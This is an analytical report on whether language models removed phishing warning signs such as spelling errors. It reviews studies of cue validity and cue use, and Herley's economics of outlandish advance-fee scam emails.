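# Which Warning Signs of Fraud AI Removed, and What People Relied On to Avoid Being Defrauded

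## What a tell is, and the argument that AI removed them

In fraud, someone lies to a person or an organisation to get them to hand over money, or something that gives access to money, such as a password. Phishing is fraud in which a message impersonates a sender the recipient trusts, often a bank, a delivery firm or a colleague, to get a click, a password or a payment. It can come by email, text, direct message on social media or phone call, according to *Recognize and Report Phishing* from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

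Fraudsters send a generic message unchanged to many people, but write a tailored message for one recipient using facts about them, a practice also known as spear phishing. Tailoring can raise the success rate, according to *SoK* (Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues, 2022), a review of 45 studies of how people respond to phishing.

A tell is a feature of a message, call or conversation that could reveal it as fraudulent. Official advice has long consisted largely of lists of tells. The list in CISA's *Avoiding Social Engineering and Phishing Attacks* includes a sender's address with a few characters changed, a greeting such as "Dear Valued Customer", a link whose text doesn't match its destination, and bad grammar and spelling. CISA included bad grammar and spelling because reputable institutions employ people to proofread what they send to customers.

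That reason is weaker than it was, because language models, AI systems trained to produce text, such as those behind chatbots, write clean prose for anyone who asks. The FBI warned in *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) that such tools can correct human errors that might otherwise have revealed a fraud. CISA's newer advice says poor grammar "used to be" a common sign. Report Fraud, the British police service, still lists spelling mistakes as a sign, with a caveat about AI. Whether ordinary people have lost their main protection, as this might suggest, depends on how useful the tell was and whether anyone was using it.

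### Cue validity and cue use

Cue validity is how much more often a tell occurs in fraudulent messages than in genuine ones. Cue use is how much a tell affects people's decisions. People can ignore a tell with high validity or rely on one with low validity.

The sender's address is a valid tell that many people ignore. In *Do Users Focus on the Correct Cues*, Parsons, Butavicius and colleagues (2015) had five experts rate 25 phishing and 25 genuine emails on a five-point scale. The genuine emails averaged 4.40 and the phishing emails 3.07 on whether they appeared to come from the claimed sender, one of the widest gaps among the thirteen features. The researchers then looked at how 59 students had sorted the same emails. The students handled 52% of emails correctly when the sender looked right and 50% when it did not. Anyone relying on the sender should have scored above 50% in both groups,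 by keeping most of the first and deleting most of the second. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), an eye-tracking study, 64% of those who resisted a phishing email had paid attention to the sender's address, against 36% of those who fell for it. Careful readers probably look at other things too, so the address may not explain all of that difference.

The browser padlock is the reverse case, a sign that people trust but that no longer distinguishes legitimate sites from fraudulent ones. It appears beside a web address when the site uses HTTPS, which encrypts the connection but does not show who runs the site. CISA's older advice still included looking for it, and when few fraudulent sites used encryption, a missing padlock was at least some kind of tell. Then certificates became free and automatic. The security firm PhishLabs examined 54,631 phishing sites in the third quarter of 2017 and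 found HTTPS on almost a quarter of them, up from under 3% a year before, according to the *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2017) from the APWG, an industry body that tracks phishing. By 2023 nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS, according to the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), in which Google's browser developers explained why they were moving away from the padlock.

People kept trusting the browser padlock. Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, in *It builds trust with the customers*, showed 1,880 Americans a picture of an unfamiliar online shop. With the padlock in view, 74% said they would probably go on with their order, compared with 50% without it. Only 11% understood that the icon refers only to the connection. The researchers concede that an imaginary purchase in a survey may well draw more attention to the padlock than a real one would. Still, the padlock's history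 resembles what people now fear from AI. Fraudsters used to skip the padlock, but once it became free, its validity as a cue collapsed and people went on relying on it.

Psychologists have a formal version of the distinction, the lens model, which grew out of Egon Brunswik's work in the 1950s. It takes one list of features and fits two equations to it, one predicting the truth and one predicting a person's verdicts. A feature's weight in the equation for the truth measures its cue validity, and its weight in the equation for the verdicts measures its cue use. These weights allow for the other features present, so they are not quite the same as a difference in frequency. Molinaro and Bolton (2018), in *Evaluating the applicability of the double system lens model*, applied it to ten students who sorted emails into "keep" and "suspicious". Requests for personal information had a weight of 0.007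 in the truth and 0.341 in the verdicts of the student who did worst. The model then breaks down a person's success:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

Here r_a is the correlation between verdicts and truth. R_e measures how well the listed features predict the truth, R_s how well they predict the person's own verdicts, and G how closely the two sets of predictions match. C measures any agreement between verdicts and truth that the features don't explain. For that weakest student, r_a was 0.489, with G at 0.842 and R_s at only 0.648. The student's errors came less from giving the features the wrong weights than from either applying the weights erratically or relying on something that was not on the list.

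R_e matters most for the argument about AI because it limits how well even someone who uses the tells perfectly can do. Removing a valid tell lowers R_e, and training people in what to look for can't raise it again. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of four meta-analyses, found a similar limit in detecting spoken lies. The behaviours people associated with lying overlapped heavily with the real signs, so people failed mostly because those signs were weak, not because they watched for the wrong things. Phishing emails may differ. Parsons and colleagues found that worthless features swayed students, but ten students and 38 emails are too few to settle whether weak tells or misjudged tells are the bigger problem.

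### What a spelling mistake was worth

Some arithmetic shows how much a tell can do. The figures here are invented, and real counts of errors are a separate matter. Suppose that one email in 20 is phishing, and that errors appear in 40% of phishing emails and 10% of genuine ones. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an email with an error is phishing:

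(0.40 × 0.05) ÷ (0.40 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.02 ÷ 0.115 ≈ 17%

Now suppose language models lower the error rate in phishing to 10%, the same as in genuine mail. In a thousand emails, 50 of them phishing, the counts are as follows.

| | Phishing | Genuine | Chance of phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: email with errors | 20 | 95 | 17.4% |
| Before: clean email | 30 | 855 | 3.4% |
| After: email with errors | 5 | 95 | 5% |
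| After: clean email | 45 | 855 | 5% |

Afterwards the tell carries no information. Every email, clean or not, has the 5% chance it had before anyone read it.

AI has removed a useful warning, since an error used to more than triple the probability that an email was phishing. But the absence of errors was never a good reason to feel safe. Most phishing emails in the example had none, so a clean email only lowered the probability from 5% to 3.4%. The warning was also imprecise, because a reader who deleted every email with an error would have avoided 20 phishing emails but lost 95 genuine ones.

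For that reader, the number of phishing emails that get past the rule has risen by half, from 30 to 45. For a reader who never noticed spelling, all 50 got through before and all 50 get through now. The same change in cue validity leaves the first reader much worse off and the second no worse off, because only the first used the cue.

Error rates might also not end up equal. If models removed all errors from phishing and genuine senders kept making them, a typing mistake would become evidence that an email was genuine. If genuine senders also polished their mail, and errors fell to 10% of phishing emails and 2.5% of genuine ones, an error would be as valid a tell as before, again raising the chance of phishing to 17%. But it would be too rare to help much, because only 5 of the 50 phishing emails would contain one.

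### The argument in five premises

The argument that AI has left people more exposed to fraud has five claims, the last of which is its conclusion. Different evidence bears on each claim.

1. Frauds carried the tell more often than genuine messages did. Only a count across both sorts of message can establish this. Parsons and colleagues criticised two earlier studies for categorising the features of phishing emails alone, which gives no cue validity, since nobody knows how often the same features turn up in ordinary mail.

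2. People acted on the tell. The evidence here is decisions: what people do with messages that have the tell and with messages that lack it. Their own accounts of what they look for are a poorer guide.

3. Language models remove the tell. To test this, researchers must compare fraudulent messages written by models with those written by people, preferably ones that real fraudsters sent. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre stated the capability plainly in the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat*: AI can produce lures without the translation and grammar mistakes that often reveal phishing. But the tell may have been fading anyway. A US government notice, *Protect yourself from phishing* (2022), cautioned readers that phishers' spelling and grammar were getting a lot better, and it came out in October 2022, some six weeks before ChatGPT.

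4. Nothing else does the same work. This calls for evidence about the other tells and about whatever else stands between a message and a payment. People who engaged with a fraudster and lost no money are the best witnesses. CISA, having demoted grammar, still tells people to look for urgency, requests for personal or financial information and wrong addresses, and to contact the supposed sender by another route.

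5. So more people are defrauded. Tests that set model-written messages against human-written ones bear on part of this, and records of money lost bear on the rest. Losses could rise for another reason, though. The FBI also warned that AI lets criminals write messages faster and reach more people, and that could defraud more of them even if no single message became more convincing. Separating the two is a matter of measuring uplift, the difference AI makes to a fraudster's results or costs against a stated comparator.

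The first four premises can fail separately. If people never acted on spelling, its disappearance cost them nothing, however valid it was.

### Three kinds of study and their blind spots

Laboratory studies ask people to sort or rate a set of emails, around 40 on average in the research that Zhuo and colleagues reviewed. This design is well suited to measuring cue use because researchers get many decisions from each person and can see genuine emails wrongly rejected as well as phishing emails wrongly accepted. The studies cannot show how people behave when phishing is not on their minds. *Falling for Phishing* (2021) told its participants that the study concerned phishing, and acknowledged that this may have made them examine the emails more closely than usual. The absence of real consequences may have the opposite effect and make people careless.

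The mix of emails in experiments also distorts how useful a tell looks. In *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, as in many such experiments, half the emails were phishing, a far higher share than in most inboxes. With the invented error rates used earlier, an error in an email from such a set raises the chance that it is phishing from 50% to 80%. The tell looks far more useful because phishing is so common in the set, although it is only as valid as before.

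Participants are also usually reading somebody else's mail. Molinaro and Bolton's students sorted the inbox of a fictional department chair, so the researchers had to leave the sender's address out of their analysis. Students in the study by Parsons and colleagues could not know whether the imaginary recipient had an account with the bank named in the message. Laboratory studies therefore provide little evidence about fit, meaning how well a message matches what the recipient is expecting or doing.

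Test emails sent to real inboxes avoid most of this. An employer or researcher sends a harmless imitation of phishing to people who do not know it is coming, and records who follows the link. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) gives a rare comparison of the two methods. When participants in a role-play saw a security warning on an email, the share who said they would click fell by between 12.3% and 37.9%. In real inboxes, the warning also cut clicks, from 48.9% to 37.2%.

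Clicking on a phishing email doesn't always lead to a loss, however. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 192,840 test emails that a large American university delivered to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Recipients followed the link in 12.47% of delivered emails. Where the system also recorded whether people entered their login details, 2.99% did. Nobody lost money, because no fraudster was involved, and such a test can't show whether a bank or a colleague would have stepped in. Clicks on phishing emails alone also can't show whether people who clicked less had got better at telling fraud from genuine mail or had just become wary of everything.

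Click records also make it easy to overestimate how much one click leads to another. Staff who clicked on one test email clicked on the next 20% of the time, against 9% for other staff. Hydari and colleagues attributed most of this gap to lasting differences between people. They estimated that the click itself, together with the training page that followed it, raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

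Of these methods, only surveys and interviews with people targeted by fraudsters capture real fraud and real losses. They miss anyone who never discovered the fraud, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't. They are weakest when they ask people to explain their own judgments. People commonly say that liars avoid eye contact, yet in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* eye contact correlated only weakly (−0.15) with whom they actually judged to be lying. Ackerley, Morrison and colleagues (2022), in *Errors, Irregularities, and Misdirection*, asked 145 people which features of an email had guided them, and separately tested how skilfully they used such features. Skilled and unskilled participants named the same kinds of features.

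## Spelling and grammar errors as a warning sign

Bad spelling is the best-known warning sign of phishing, and researchers were studying it long before chatbots could write the messages. That makes it a good test of two premises in the argument about AI: that fraudulent messages contained errors more often than genuine ones did, and that people acted on those errors. Errors were more common in phishing, though by less than the usual advice implies. There is much less evidence that people acted on them, and a good deal of it is self-reported.

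### How far errors separated phishing from genuine mail

Parsons and colleagues offer the most useful evidence, because half of their 50 emails were genuine. They took thirteen features from earlier research on what influences people's judgments, and five experts rated the emails on them. Four of the experts were registered psychologists and one had a doctorate in information security. For most features, they rated their agreement with a statement, such as that the email had spelling or grammatical irregularities, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their ratings matched closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.918, where 1 means perfect agreement.

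Phishing emails averaged 2.35 for errors and genuine emails 1.62. That difference of 0.73 means more if emails of the same sort all score alike than if their scores are widely scattered. Dividing it by the typical spread of the ratings gives a standardised gap, which allows a fair comparison between features. The standard deviations for errors were 1.03 among phishing emails and 0.60 among genuine ones, so the gap is:

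(2.35 − 1.62) ÷ √((1.03² + 0.60²) ÷ 2) = 0.73 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 0.87

The table repeats this calculation for all thirteen features, using the averages and standard deviations that Parsons and colleagues report. The last two columns give the share of emails that 59 students handled correctly when the feature was present and when it was absent.

| Feature | Phishing | Genuine | Standardised gap | Students correct, present | Students correct, absent |
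|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links are legitimate | 2.01 | 4.16 | 3.9 | 58% | 46% |
| Appears to come from claimed sender | 3.07 | 4.40 | 1.7 | 52% | 50% |
| Personalised to recipient | 1.47 | 3.18 | 1.6 | 67% | 44% |
| Consistent message | 4.08 | 4.54 | 1.0 | – | – |
| Spelling or grammar errors | 2.35 | 1.62 | 0.9 | 43% | 55% |
| Threatened loss | 1.24 | 0.70 | 0.8 | 49% | 53% |
| Urgent | 2.98 | 2.44 | 0.7 | 42% | 55% |
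| Important | 2.38 | 2.82 | 0.7 | 75% | 46% |
| Promised gain | 1.49 | 1.18 | 0.5 | 50% | 55% |
| Professional appearance | 3.49 | 3.90 | 0.4 | 54% | 44% |
| Security advice | 1.87 | 2.14 | 0.3 | – | – |
| Familiar organisation | 3.92 | 3.93 | 0.0 | 52% | 51% |
| Legal or copyright notice | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.0 | 45% | 55% |

The experts rated gains and losses on a different scale. Parsons and colleagues left consistency and security advice out of the analysis of students because only two of the 50 emails were inconsistent and only five contained security advice.

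Errors rank fifth. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.87 would mean that a random phishing email scored higher for errors than a random genuine one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The equivalent figure is about 89% for the sender and over 99% for links. The figure for links is probably too high. Asking an expert whether an email's links are legitimate is close to asking whether the email is phishing, so the experts' overall verdicts may have influenced their ratings. The ratings for errors are less open to this problem, because spelling can be judged without deciding who sent the email.

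The sample of fifty emails, 25 of each kind, was also small. The true gap for errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.4, and the difference only just met the strict threshold that Parsons and colleagues set because they were running thirteen tests. Urgency, another warning sign in official advice, did not meet it.

The phishing emails' average of 2.35 is below the midpoint of the scale, so the experts leaned towards disagreeing that these emails contained errors. An error was a reason for suspicion, but many phishing emails had none, years before language models could have corrected them.

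### How common errors were in real phishing

Counts of errors in real phishing emails vary. In *F for Fake* (2011), Blythe, Petrie and Clark analysed 100 phishing emails that the public archive MillerSmiles had collected over a few days in late October 2009. Most impersonated banks or building societies. Of the 100 emails, 38% had no obvious errors, half had one or two, and 11% had three or more. The most common errors were missing or misused articles, wrong tenses and wrong word forms, such as "we advice you". Many of the error-free emails reused text from genuine advertising for banks and security services, so a fraudster who wrote poor English could already send good English by copying it.

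*Peering into the Phish Bowl* (Neil, Dawkins and colleagues, 2023), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and North Carolina State University, found a higher figure, with spelling or grammar irregularities in 50 of 59 phishing emails (85%). The emails came from the "phish bowls" of Taft College, the University of California, Santa Cruz, and the University of Vermont, which are public collections of phishing reported by people at each institution. Three researchers rated the emails with the NIST Phish Scale, which uses a list of 23 tells and an email's fit with the recipient's situation to estimate how hard it is to spot. They counted 204 spelling or grammar irregularities, about four for each email that had any, and no other tell occurred so often.

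The two teams may have defined "error" differently, and bank phishing from 2009 may differ from phishing aimed at universities more than a decade later. An email also gets into a phish bowl because somebody noticed and reported it, as Neil and colleagues acknowledge. If errors help people notice phishing, a phish bowl will overrepresent emails with errors. MillerSmiles also relied on reports, so even its 62% may be too high for phishing as a whole.

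There are also signs that misspelling had become rarer than bad grammar. For an experiment in *Forest or trees?*, Conway, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected phishing emails that they and their colleagues had received over roughly two years. Spelling errors made up 0% of the words, typing errors 2% and grammatical errors 8%. Spellcheckers could explain this, since they catch a misspelt word more reliably than a missing article. But fraudsters may have written some of these emails with a language model, so the collection is an uncertain guide to phishing emails from before such models.

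None of these counts included genuine mail, so they don't show how often genuine emails contain errors. The value of an error as a warning depends heavily on that rate. Suppose that 62% of phishing emails contain errors and that, as in the earlier invented example, one email in 20 is phishing. If 10% of genuine emails also contain errors, an error raises the chance that an email is phishing from 5% to about 25%. If 30% do, the chance rises to only about 10%.

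Conversely, a feature can be common in phishing emails and still be a poor warning sign. The most common feature in the phish bowls was imitating a work or business process, in 92% of emails, followed by posing as a friend, colleague, supervisor or authority figure, in 86%. Genuine work emails also concern work processes and come from supervisors, so a student or employee who treated every such email as suspect would distrust most of their important mail.

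### Whether errors changed what people did

The students in the study by Parsons and colleagues handled 43% of emails with errors correctly, compared with 55% of emails without errors. This seems surprising, because anyone who treated errors as a warning should have found the emails with errors easier.

The difference in which emails had the errors probably explains this. The researchers had not told these students that the study was about phishing. The students played someone managing an inbox, and could keep an email, flag it, delete it, or delete it and block the sender. Keeping a genuine email and deleting a phishing email both counted as correct. Anyone who tends to keep emails would therefore score well on a group of mostly genuine ones, whether or not they had noticed anything about them.

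The figures Parsons and colleagues give for personalisation show how strong this effect can be. Only two of the 17 personalised emails were phishing, compared with 23 of the other 33. A student who kept every email would have handled 88% of the personalised emails correctly and 30% of the rest, without checking whether any of them were personalised. The students' actual scores were 67% and 44%, and some of that difference must come from the uneven share of phishing emails in the two groups.

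Emails with errors, by contrast, were probably nearly all phishing, since the genuine emails scored low for errors and varied little. If so, students deleted roughly 43% of those phishing emails. The emails whose links the experts did not accept as legitimate must also have been mostly phishing, and students handled 46% of those correctly. These figures are so close that the errors seem to have given little extra warning. A student who deleted every email with errors would have scored far above 43%.

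That reading is still an inference. Several warning signs occurred in the same email, and Parsons and colleagues say their results do not show the effect of any single one. An email with errors might also have had an urgent tone that made students less suspicious, or a subject that gave them a reason to keep it. People also delete emails that bore them, so deleting one does not necessarily show suspicion. A better test would give people the same email with and without errors and compare how often each version persuaded them.

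One laboratory experiment did separate awkward wording from other features. Participants classified spam emails by whether the prose was awkward, the structure abnormal or the premise implausible, judging two of these features at a time. The researchers analysed the answers with general recognition theory, which extends signal detection theory to several features at once. Signal detection theory separately measures how well a person can tell awkward prose from normal prose (discriminability) and how much awkwardness the person needs before calling it awkward (the decision criterion). General recognition theory lets researchers test whether either measure changes when another feature changes.

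Participants classified emails most accurately when the two features were both abnormal or both normal. In most cases, an abnormality in one feature also made an abnormality in the other easier to detect. For example, participants distinguished awkward from normal prose better when the email's structure was abnormal. They also shifted their criterion, becoming more willing to call one feature abnormal when the other was.

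This suggests that an error could make a reader more likely to notice whatever else was wrong. By the same reasoning, clean prose could make a strange layout or an unlikely story harder to spot, so losing errors as a warning sign would be worse than their modest validity implies. But every email in the experiment was spam, and participants were labelling its features rather than deciding whether to trust it. The results therefore show what people notice when asked to look, but not whether they use it to judge an email.

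People can fail to notice spelling errors when they read, but screen readers, programs that read text aloud, can make the errors easier to catch. Blythe and colleagues interviewed eight blind email users, who seemed less vulnerable to phishing than sighted users. The researchers had expected them to be more vulnerable because they would miss visual warnings. Their screen readers turned misspelt words into garbled sounds, which the interviewees spotted immediately even with the speech running fast. One said, "I've never thought of my screen reader as a security device before". None of the eight fell for any of the ten phishing emails they heard.

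All eight were very comfortable with computers and knew they were looking for phishing, so the screen reader may explain little of their success. Blythe and colleagues also ran an online survey of 224 people, 32 of them blind or partially sighted, and predicted that the blind and partially sighted respondents would outperform the sighted ones, but they did no better. If hearing the errors was an advantage, it was too small to show up in the survey.

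### What people say they look for, and what they look at

People often mention spelling when researchers ask how they spot fraud. *Clicking on Phishing Hyperlinks* (Ribeiro, Cardoso and Guedes, 2026) surveyed 449 people in Portugal between February and April 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. Most were women, and the average age was about 29. Each person saw two phishing emails with language errors and two genuine emails without any. They said whether they would open the link, then chose their reasons from a list.

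Careless writing was the most common specific objection to the two phishing emails. Of all participants, 38% ticked it for one email and 48% for the other. More people ticked the vaguer statement that the email looked illegitimate (54% and 67%). Both emails contained errors, but about half of those who refused to open the link in either email did not give careless writing as a reason.

The list of reasons offered to participants probably raised the figures for spelling, because it had an entry for careless writing but none for the sender's address. Participants could also add reasons in their own words, and 25 did so for the second phishing email. Of these, 15 objected to the address. If the address had been on the list, participants might well have chosen it about as often as spelling.

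The answers about the genuine emails raise a bigger doubt. Neither email contained errors, yet 27 people gave careless writing as a reason for refusing one, and 11 gave it for the other. Of the 58 people who would have opened the link in the first phishing email, 12 cited its careful writing, although it contained errors. These numbers are small, and some people may have ticked boxes without much thought, but they fit a familiar problem with asking people to explain their judgments. Someone who has already decided that an email is bad may then call its writing bad, in which case the explanation is poor evidence of what prompted the decision.

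People who say they would be suspicious of spelling mistakes do not seem to be better at spotting phishing. Blythe and colleagues asked survey respondents whether they would be suspicious of an official email with spelling or grammatical mistakes, and had them sort ten phishing emails from ten genuine ones. The answers did not predict how accurately respondents sorted the emails. Caution about unknown senders and keeping software up to date did predict accuracy, though very weakly. Part of the reason may be that most respondents agreed that misspelt official mail was suspicious, so their answers varied too little to explain why some did better than others.

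Conway and colleagues instead recorded what people looked at. They showed 87 people emails with every part blurred. Participants clicked on a part, such as the subject line, sender's address, logo, greeting, link, main text or sign-off, to make it legible, and could read only one part at a time. Then they judged whether the email was phishing. Half of them also had to remember a pattern of shaded squares during the task, which left less attention for the email. The researchers analysed seven phishing and seven genuine emails that all had the same parts.

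Participants judged about 80% of both genuine and phishing emails correctly. Their behaviour partly predicted success with genuine emails. Those who spent longer on the sign-off did better, and those who spent longer on the logo or greeting did worse. For phishing emails, Conway and colleagues found that which parts people opened, how often they opened them and how long they read them did not predict who would spot the phishing. People were better at spotting it if they had no squares to remember and were not inclined to rely on gut feeling.

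Participants judged phishing emails correctly 75% of the time when they opened the sender's address and 97% of the time when they did not. This is presumably because unsure participants kept clicking while those who had already seen enough stopped early, not because reading the address made people worse. Wrong answers also took longer than right ones, about 22 seconds compared with 18. Conway and colleagues conclude that people may judge a phishing email from an overall impression, so training them to check one item after another may have limits.

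This is weaker evidence than it may appear against the idea that people relied on spelling errors. Errors had no separate label in the experiment. They were in the main text and perhaps in the subject line or sign-off, so a participant could read the text and either miss the errors or decide entirely because of them, and the record of clicks would look the same. A reader can also notice a misspelt word in a fraction of a second, so time is a poor measure of whether the error mattered. Each person saw only seven phishing emails, and most people judged most of them correctly, so there was little variation to explain. The finding counts against the idea that good judges follow a visible routine, but it does not show that they ignore bad writing.

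The evidence suggests that people rely on features they can notice without much thought. In *Surface vs semantic feature priority in phishing email judgments*, Bohil (2026) had 58 people rate how noticeable five features were in 50 emails, and how authentic and how dangerous each email seemed. A statistical model using only the links that urged action and the email's abnormal structure explained these judgments more simply than one using plausibility, personalisation and disproportionate benefit. Spelling was not one of the five features, but it is also visible on the surface. Readers who judge emails this way might well use spelling errors when they are present, and would have little to rely on when there are none. However, the same people gave both sets of ratings, so some may have rated an email's links as more noticeable because they already distrusted the email.

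### The genuine messages that contain errors

Warning signs can make people reject genuine messages. Parsons and colleagues point out that poor spelling and grammar are common in genuine emails, and advise teaching people that such signs are indicative but not infallible. People already err on the side of suspicion when researchers have them thinking about phishing. In the Portuguese survey, Ribeiro and colleagues told people beforehand that the study was about phishing, and 56% would not have opened the link in one genuine email and 31% would not have opened it in the other. The forewarning may have made them warier than usual. The emails could also have been irrelevant to them, as many people said they had no connection with the sender.

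Some people who received a survey from Blythe and colleagues took it for phishing. The survey offered a £10 Amazon voucher to the first 200 people to finish it, and rewriting the instructions had left several accidental errors and inconsistencies in the text. One recipient wondered whether the researchers were trying to arouse suspicion as part of a psychology experiment. Others completed the survey but withheld the email address they needed to give to receive the voucher, because they thought the request for the address was the bait.

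The researchers lost some goodwill, and a few people missed out on a voucher. The harm can be greater for anyone who writes in a second language. The errors that Blythe and colleagues found most often in phishing, such as missing articles and wrong tenses, are also typical of people still learning English. A reader who treats these errors as a sign of fraud will also distrust an honest supplier, job applicant or relative who makes them.

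None of these studies measured how much mail such senders lose, but the invented inbox from earlier can illustrate how the losses could fall on them. It held 950 genuine emails, 95 of which contained errors. Suppose that people writing in a second language sent 100 of the 950, and that 40% of those contained errors, the same rate as in the phishing emails. These senders wrote about a tenth of the genuine mail, but if a reader deleted every email with errors, they would have sent 40 of the 95 genuine emails lost. Errors would not help the reader tell their mail from phishing, because they would be equally common in both.

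Language models can reduce this problem, because people writing in a second language can use them to correct emails just as fraudsters can. But senders who do not use them could end up worse off if readers keep treating errors as a warning sign. In the same inbox, a reader who deleted every email with an error used to lose nearly five genuine emails for each phishing email avoided. Once models had cut the error rate in phishing emails to that of genuine ones, the reader would lose 19.

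## Whether scammers left the errors in on purpose

Many people believe that scammers write badly on purpose, to put off people too shrewd to be worth their time. If so, language models would change less than they seem to, because scammers who wanted clean prose could already have paid a fluent writer. The belief grew out of an economic argument about unbelievable stories, not spelling.

### Why an unbelievable story can pay

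In advance-fee fraud, a stranger offers a share of a fortune and then asks for fees to release it. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asked why so many of these scammers named a country famous for the fraud in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012). On a website that collects such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named somewhere else in West Africa. Herley thought stupidity was a poor explanation, since anyone who can invent a stolen fortune can also claim to be in Portugal.

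Herley's own explanation starts from the scammer's costs. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but each reply requires a long correspondence and sometimes phone calls. Most people who reply will see through the fraud or back out at the last step. These near-victims, who engage with a fraudster but lose no money, take up the scammer's time. The scammer can't tell beforehand who will pay, and the wording of the first email is the main chance to influence who replies. An outlandish story puts off sceptical people before they take up the scammer's time, so a larger share of those who reply will pay. Herley thought a less outlandish email would almost certainly bring in more replies and more payers, but less profit.

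In its simplest form, his condition is that following up replies pays only if:

share of repliers who pay × gain per payer > cost per reply

Herley writes this as d > C ÷ (G + C), where d is the share who pay, C is the cost per reply, and G is the gain after subtracting that cost. G + C is therefore the full amount the payer sent, so the two versions are equivalent.

Suppose a polished message draws 1,000 replies, ten of them from people who will pay, and a crude one draws 100, eight of them from people who will pay. Each payer sends $2,000.

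| | Replies | Payers | Profit at $30 per reply | Profit at $10 per reply | Profit at $1 per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished message | 1,000 | 10 | −$10,000 | $10,000 | $19,000 |
| Crude message | 100 | 8 | $13,000 | $15,000 | $15,900 |

At $30 per reply, the scammer breaks even when 1.5% of repliers pay. Only 1% of people who reply to the polished message pay, compared with 8% for the crude one. At $10 per reply, both messages make money, but the crude one makes more. Polishing the message adds 900 replies but only two payers, who bring in $4,000, so it is worth doing only when a reply costs less than about $4.44. Above that, finding those two people would cost the scammer more than they would pay, so they keep their money.

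### Unbelievable stories and bad spelling

Herley never mentions spelling in his paper, and he wrote that the fraud requires mastery of a language that most Nigerians do not speak natively. Retellings of the paper added the bad writing. Fox News described the emails in his study as "complete with typos". The Independent's *Let me ask you this* (2014) printed a reader's answer that credited Microsoft's research with showing that the giveaways in scam emails were deliberate and carefully calibrated.

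Errors could filter targets as an unbelievable story does only if they were more likely to put off people who would never pay than people who would. The story plausibly does this, because someone who doesn't believe in the stolen millions at the start is unlikely to pay a fee to release them later. There is no similar reason to expect that someone who notices a missing "the" would refuse to pay. Errors may not put many people off anyway, judging by the students Parsons and colleagues tested.

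Some senders misspelled words on purpose to get past spam filters. Another contributor to the Independent's column explained that these filters learn from the words in past spam, so a new misspelling of "Viagra" is more likely to get through.

### Testing the premises

Herley's premise about labour holds up well. An ex-scammer calling himself John described the work in *Interview with a Nigerian Internet Scammer*, a 2010 post on Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security. Junior gang members sent the first emails and passed on anyone who replied. A colleague then built trust and collected copies of identity documents, and someone posing as a barrister or shipping agent asked for the money.

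John also gave a rare estimate of how many repliers paid. According to Finextra's *interesting interview with 419er*, about 1% of the people he targeted replied, and perhaps one in 20 of those sent money. If each payer brought in $2,000, the gang could have spent up to $100 on each reply without losing money. Finextra cautioned that nobody had verified his identity. His gang picked addresses by hand from online forums, so a bulk mailing would probably have done worse.

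Some evidence also suggests that the old story drives sceptics away. Jakobsson and Yen, in *How Vulnerable Are We To Scams?*, asked 107 people to identify the main risk in each of eight emails, seven of them fraudulent. People did best on the two traditional Nigerian emails, and 93% answered correctly on one of them. On each of the four that fraudsters had aimed at particular recipients, such as people who had posted on Craigslist, between 42% and 63% missed the danger. In *Call to Claim your Prize*, 211 adults read a letter inviting them to phone a number to activate a prize. Almost half were at least somewhat willing to call, and those who thought the offer riskier were less willing.

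Neither experiment followed anyone as far as a payment, so neither can show that people who still reply to an outlandish story are more likely to pay. The security consultant Davi Ottenheimer disputes Herley's description of those people in a blog post that reuses Herley's title, *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* He and his mother, an anthropologist, collected these emails for seven years and found that the victims were mainly well-educated Westerners, including professors, doctors, lawyers and bankers. In his view, such people trust their own judgment because it has served them well, and the mention of Nigeria triggers a bias that lowers their guard.

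This weakens Herley's description of the victims as the "most gullible" more than his arithmetic, which only requires that the people who reply will pay. A banker confident he can handle a corrupt deal meets that condition as well as a naive person does. But if Ottenheimer is right, scammers mention Nigeria partly because it attracts the people they want, and putting off everyone else is a side effect.

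### Did anyone do it deliberately?

Herley infers scammers' reasons from what would be profitable, not from their testimony. He supposes that a scammer finds the best strategy by analysis or, more likely, by trial and error. Scammers could then keep reusing the emails that made money without understanding why an outlandish email works. Shared templates gave them a way to do this. In *A Brief History of the Internet's Favorite Scam*, Brunton describes young writers in internet cafés reworking templates that circulated by email and thumb drive, changing the names and adding fresh news.

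However, scammers can't easily learn which wording works by trial and error when payers are rare. On Herley's own figures, a scammer who can expect one payer in every thousand attempts has a 37% chance of finding none in the first thousand, so a difference in results between two wordings would mostly be due to luck.

Scammers' own accounts suggest that they wanted people to believe them. Brunton recounts Jenna Burrell's fieldwork among internet scammers in Accra, Ghana. They chose stories that they thought Westerners already believed about Africa, and expected a story about being orphaned by war to do better than an honest request for money to take computer classes. One former letter-writer told Wired in 2002 that he was told to write like "a classic novelist", in the voice of someone educated and upper-class. His account may not be reliable, because a comment under Museum of Hoaxes' *Interview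 with a Nigerian Bank Scammer* (2002) quotes a later notice in which Wired said it could not confirm some of the reporter's sources.

The emails themselves also suggest that scammers wanted to be believed. *Globalization of trust and internet confidence emails* analysed more than 500 of them, received over nine years, and identified distinct strategies for conveying trust and reputation. In 2002 The Vindicator's *INTERNET 'Nigerian scam' has new look, victims* reported that many scammers had dropped names such as Princess Rose Ike, which readers had learned to delete on sight, for plainer ones such as Dr. Peter Newton. Scammers who wanted sceptics to delete their emails would have had good reason to keep the familiar names.

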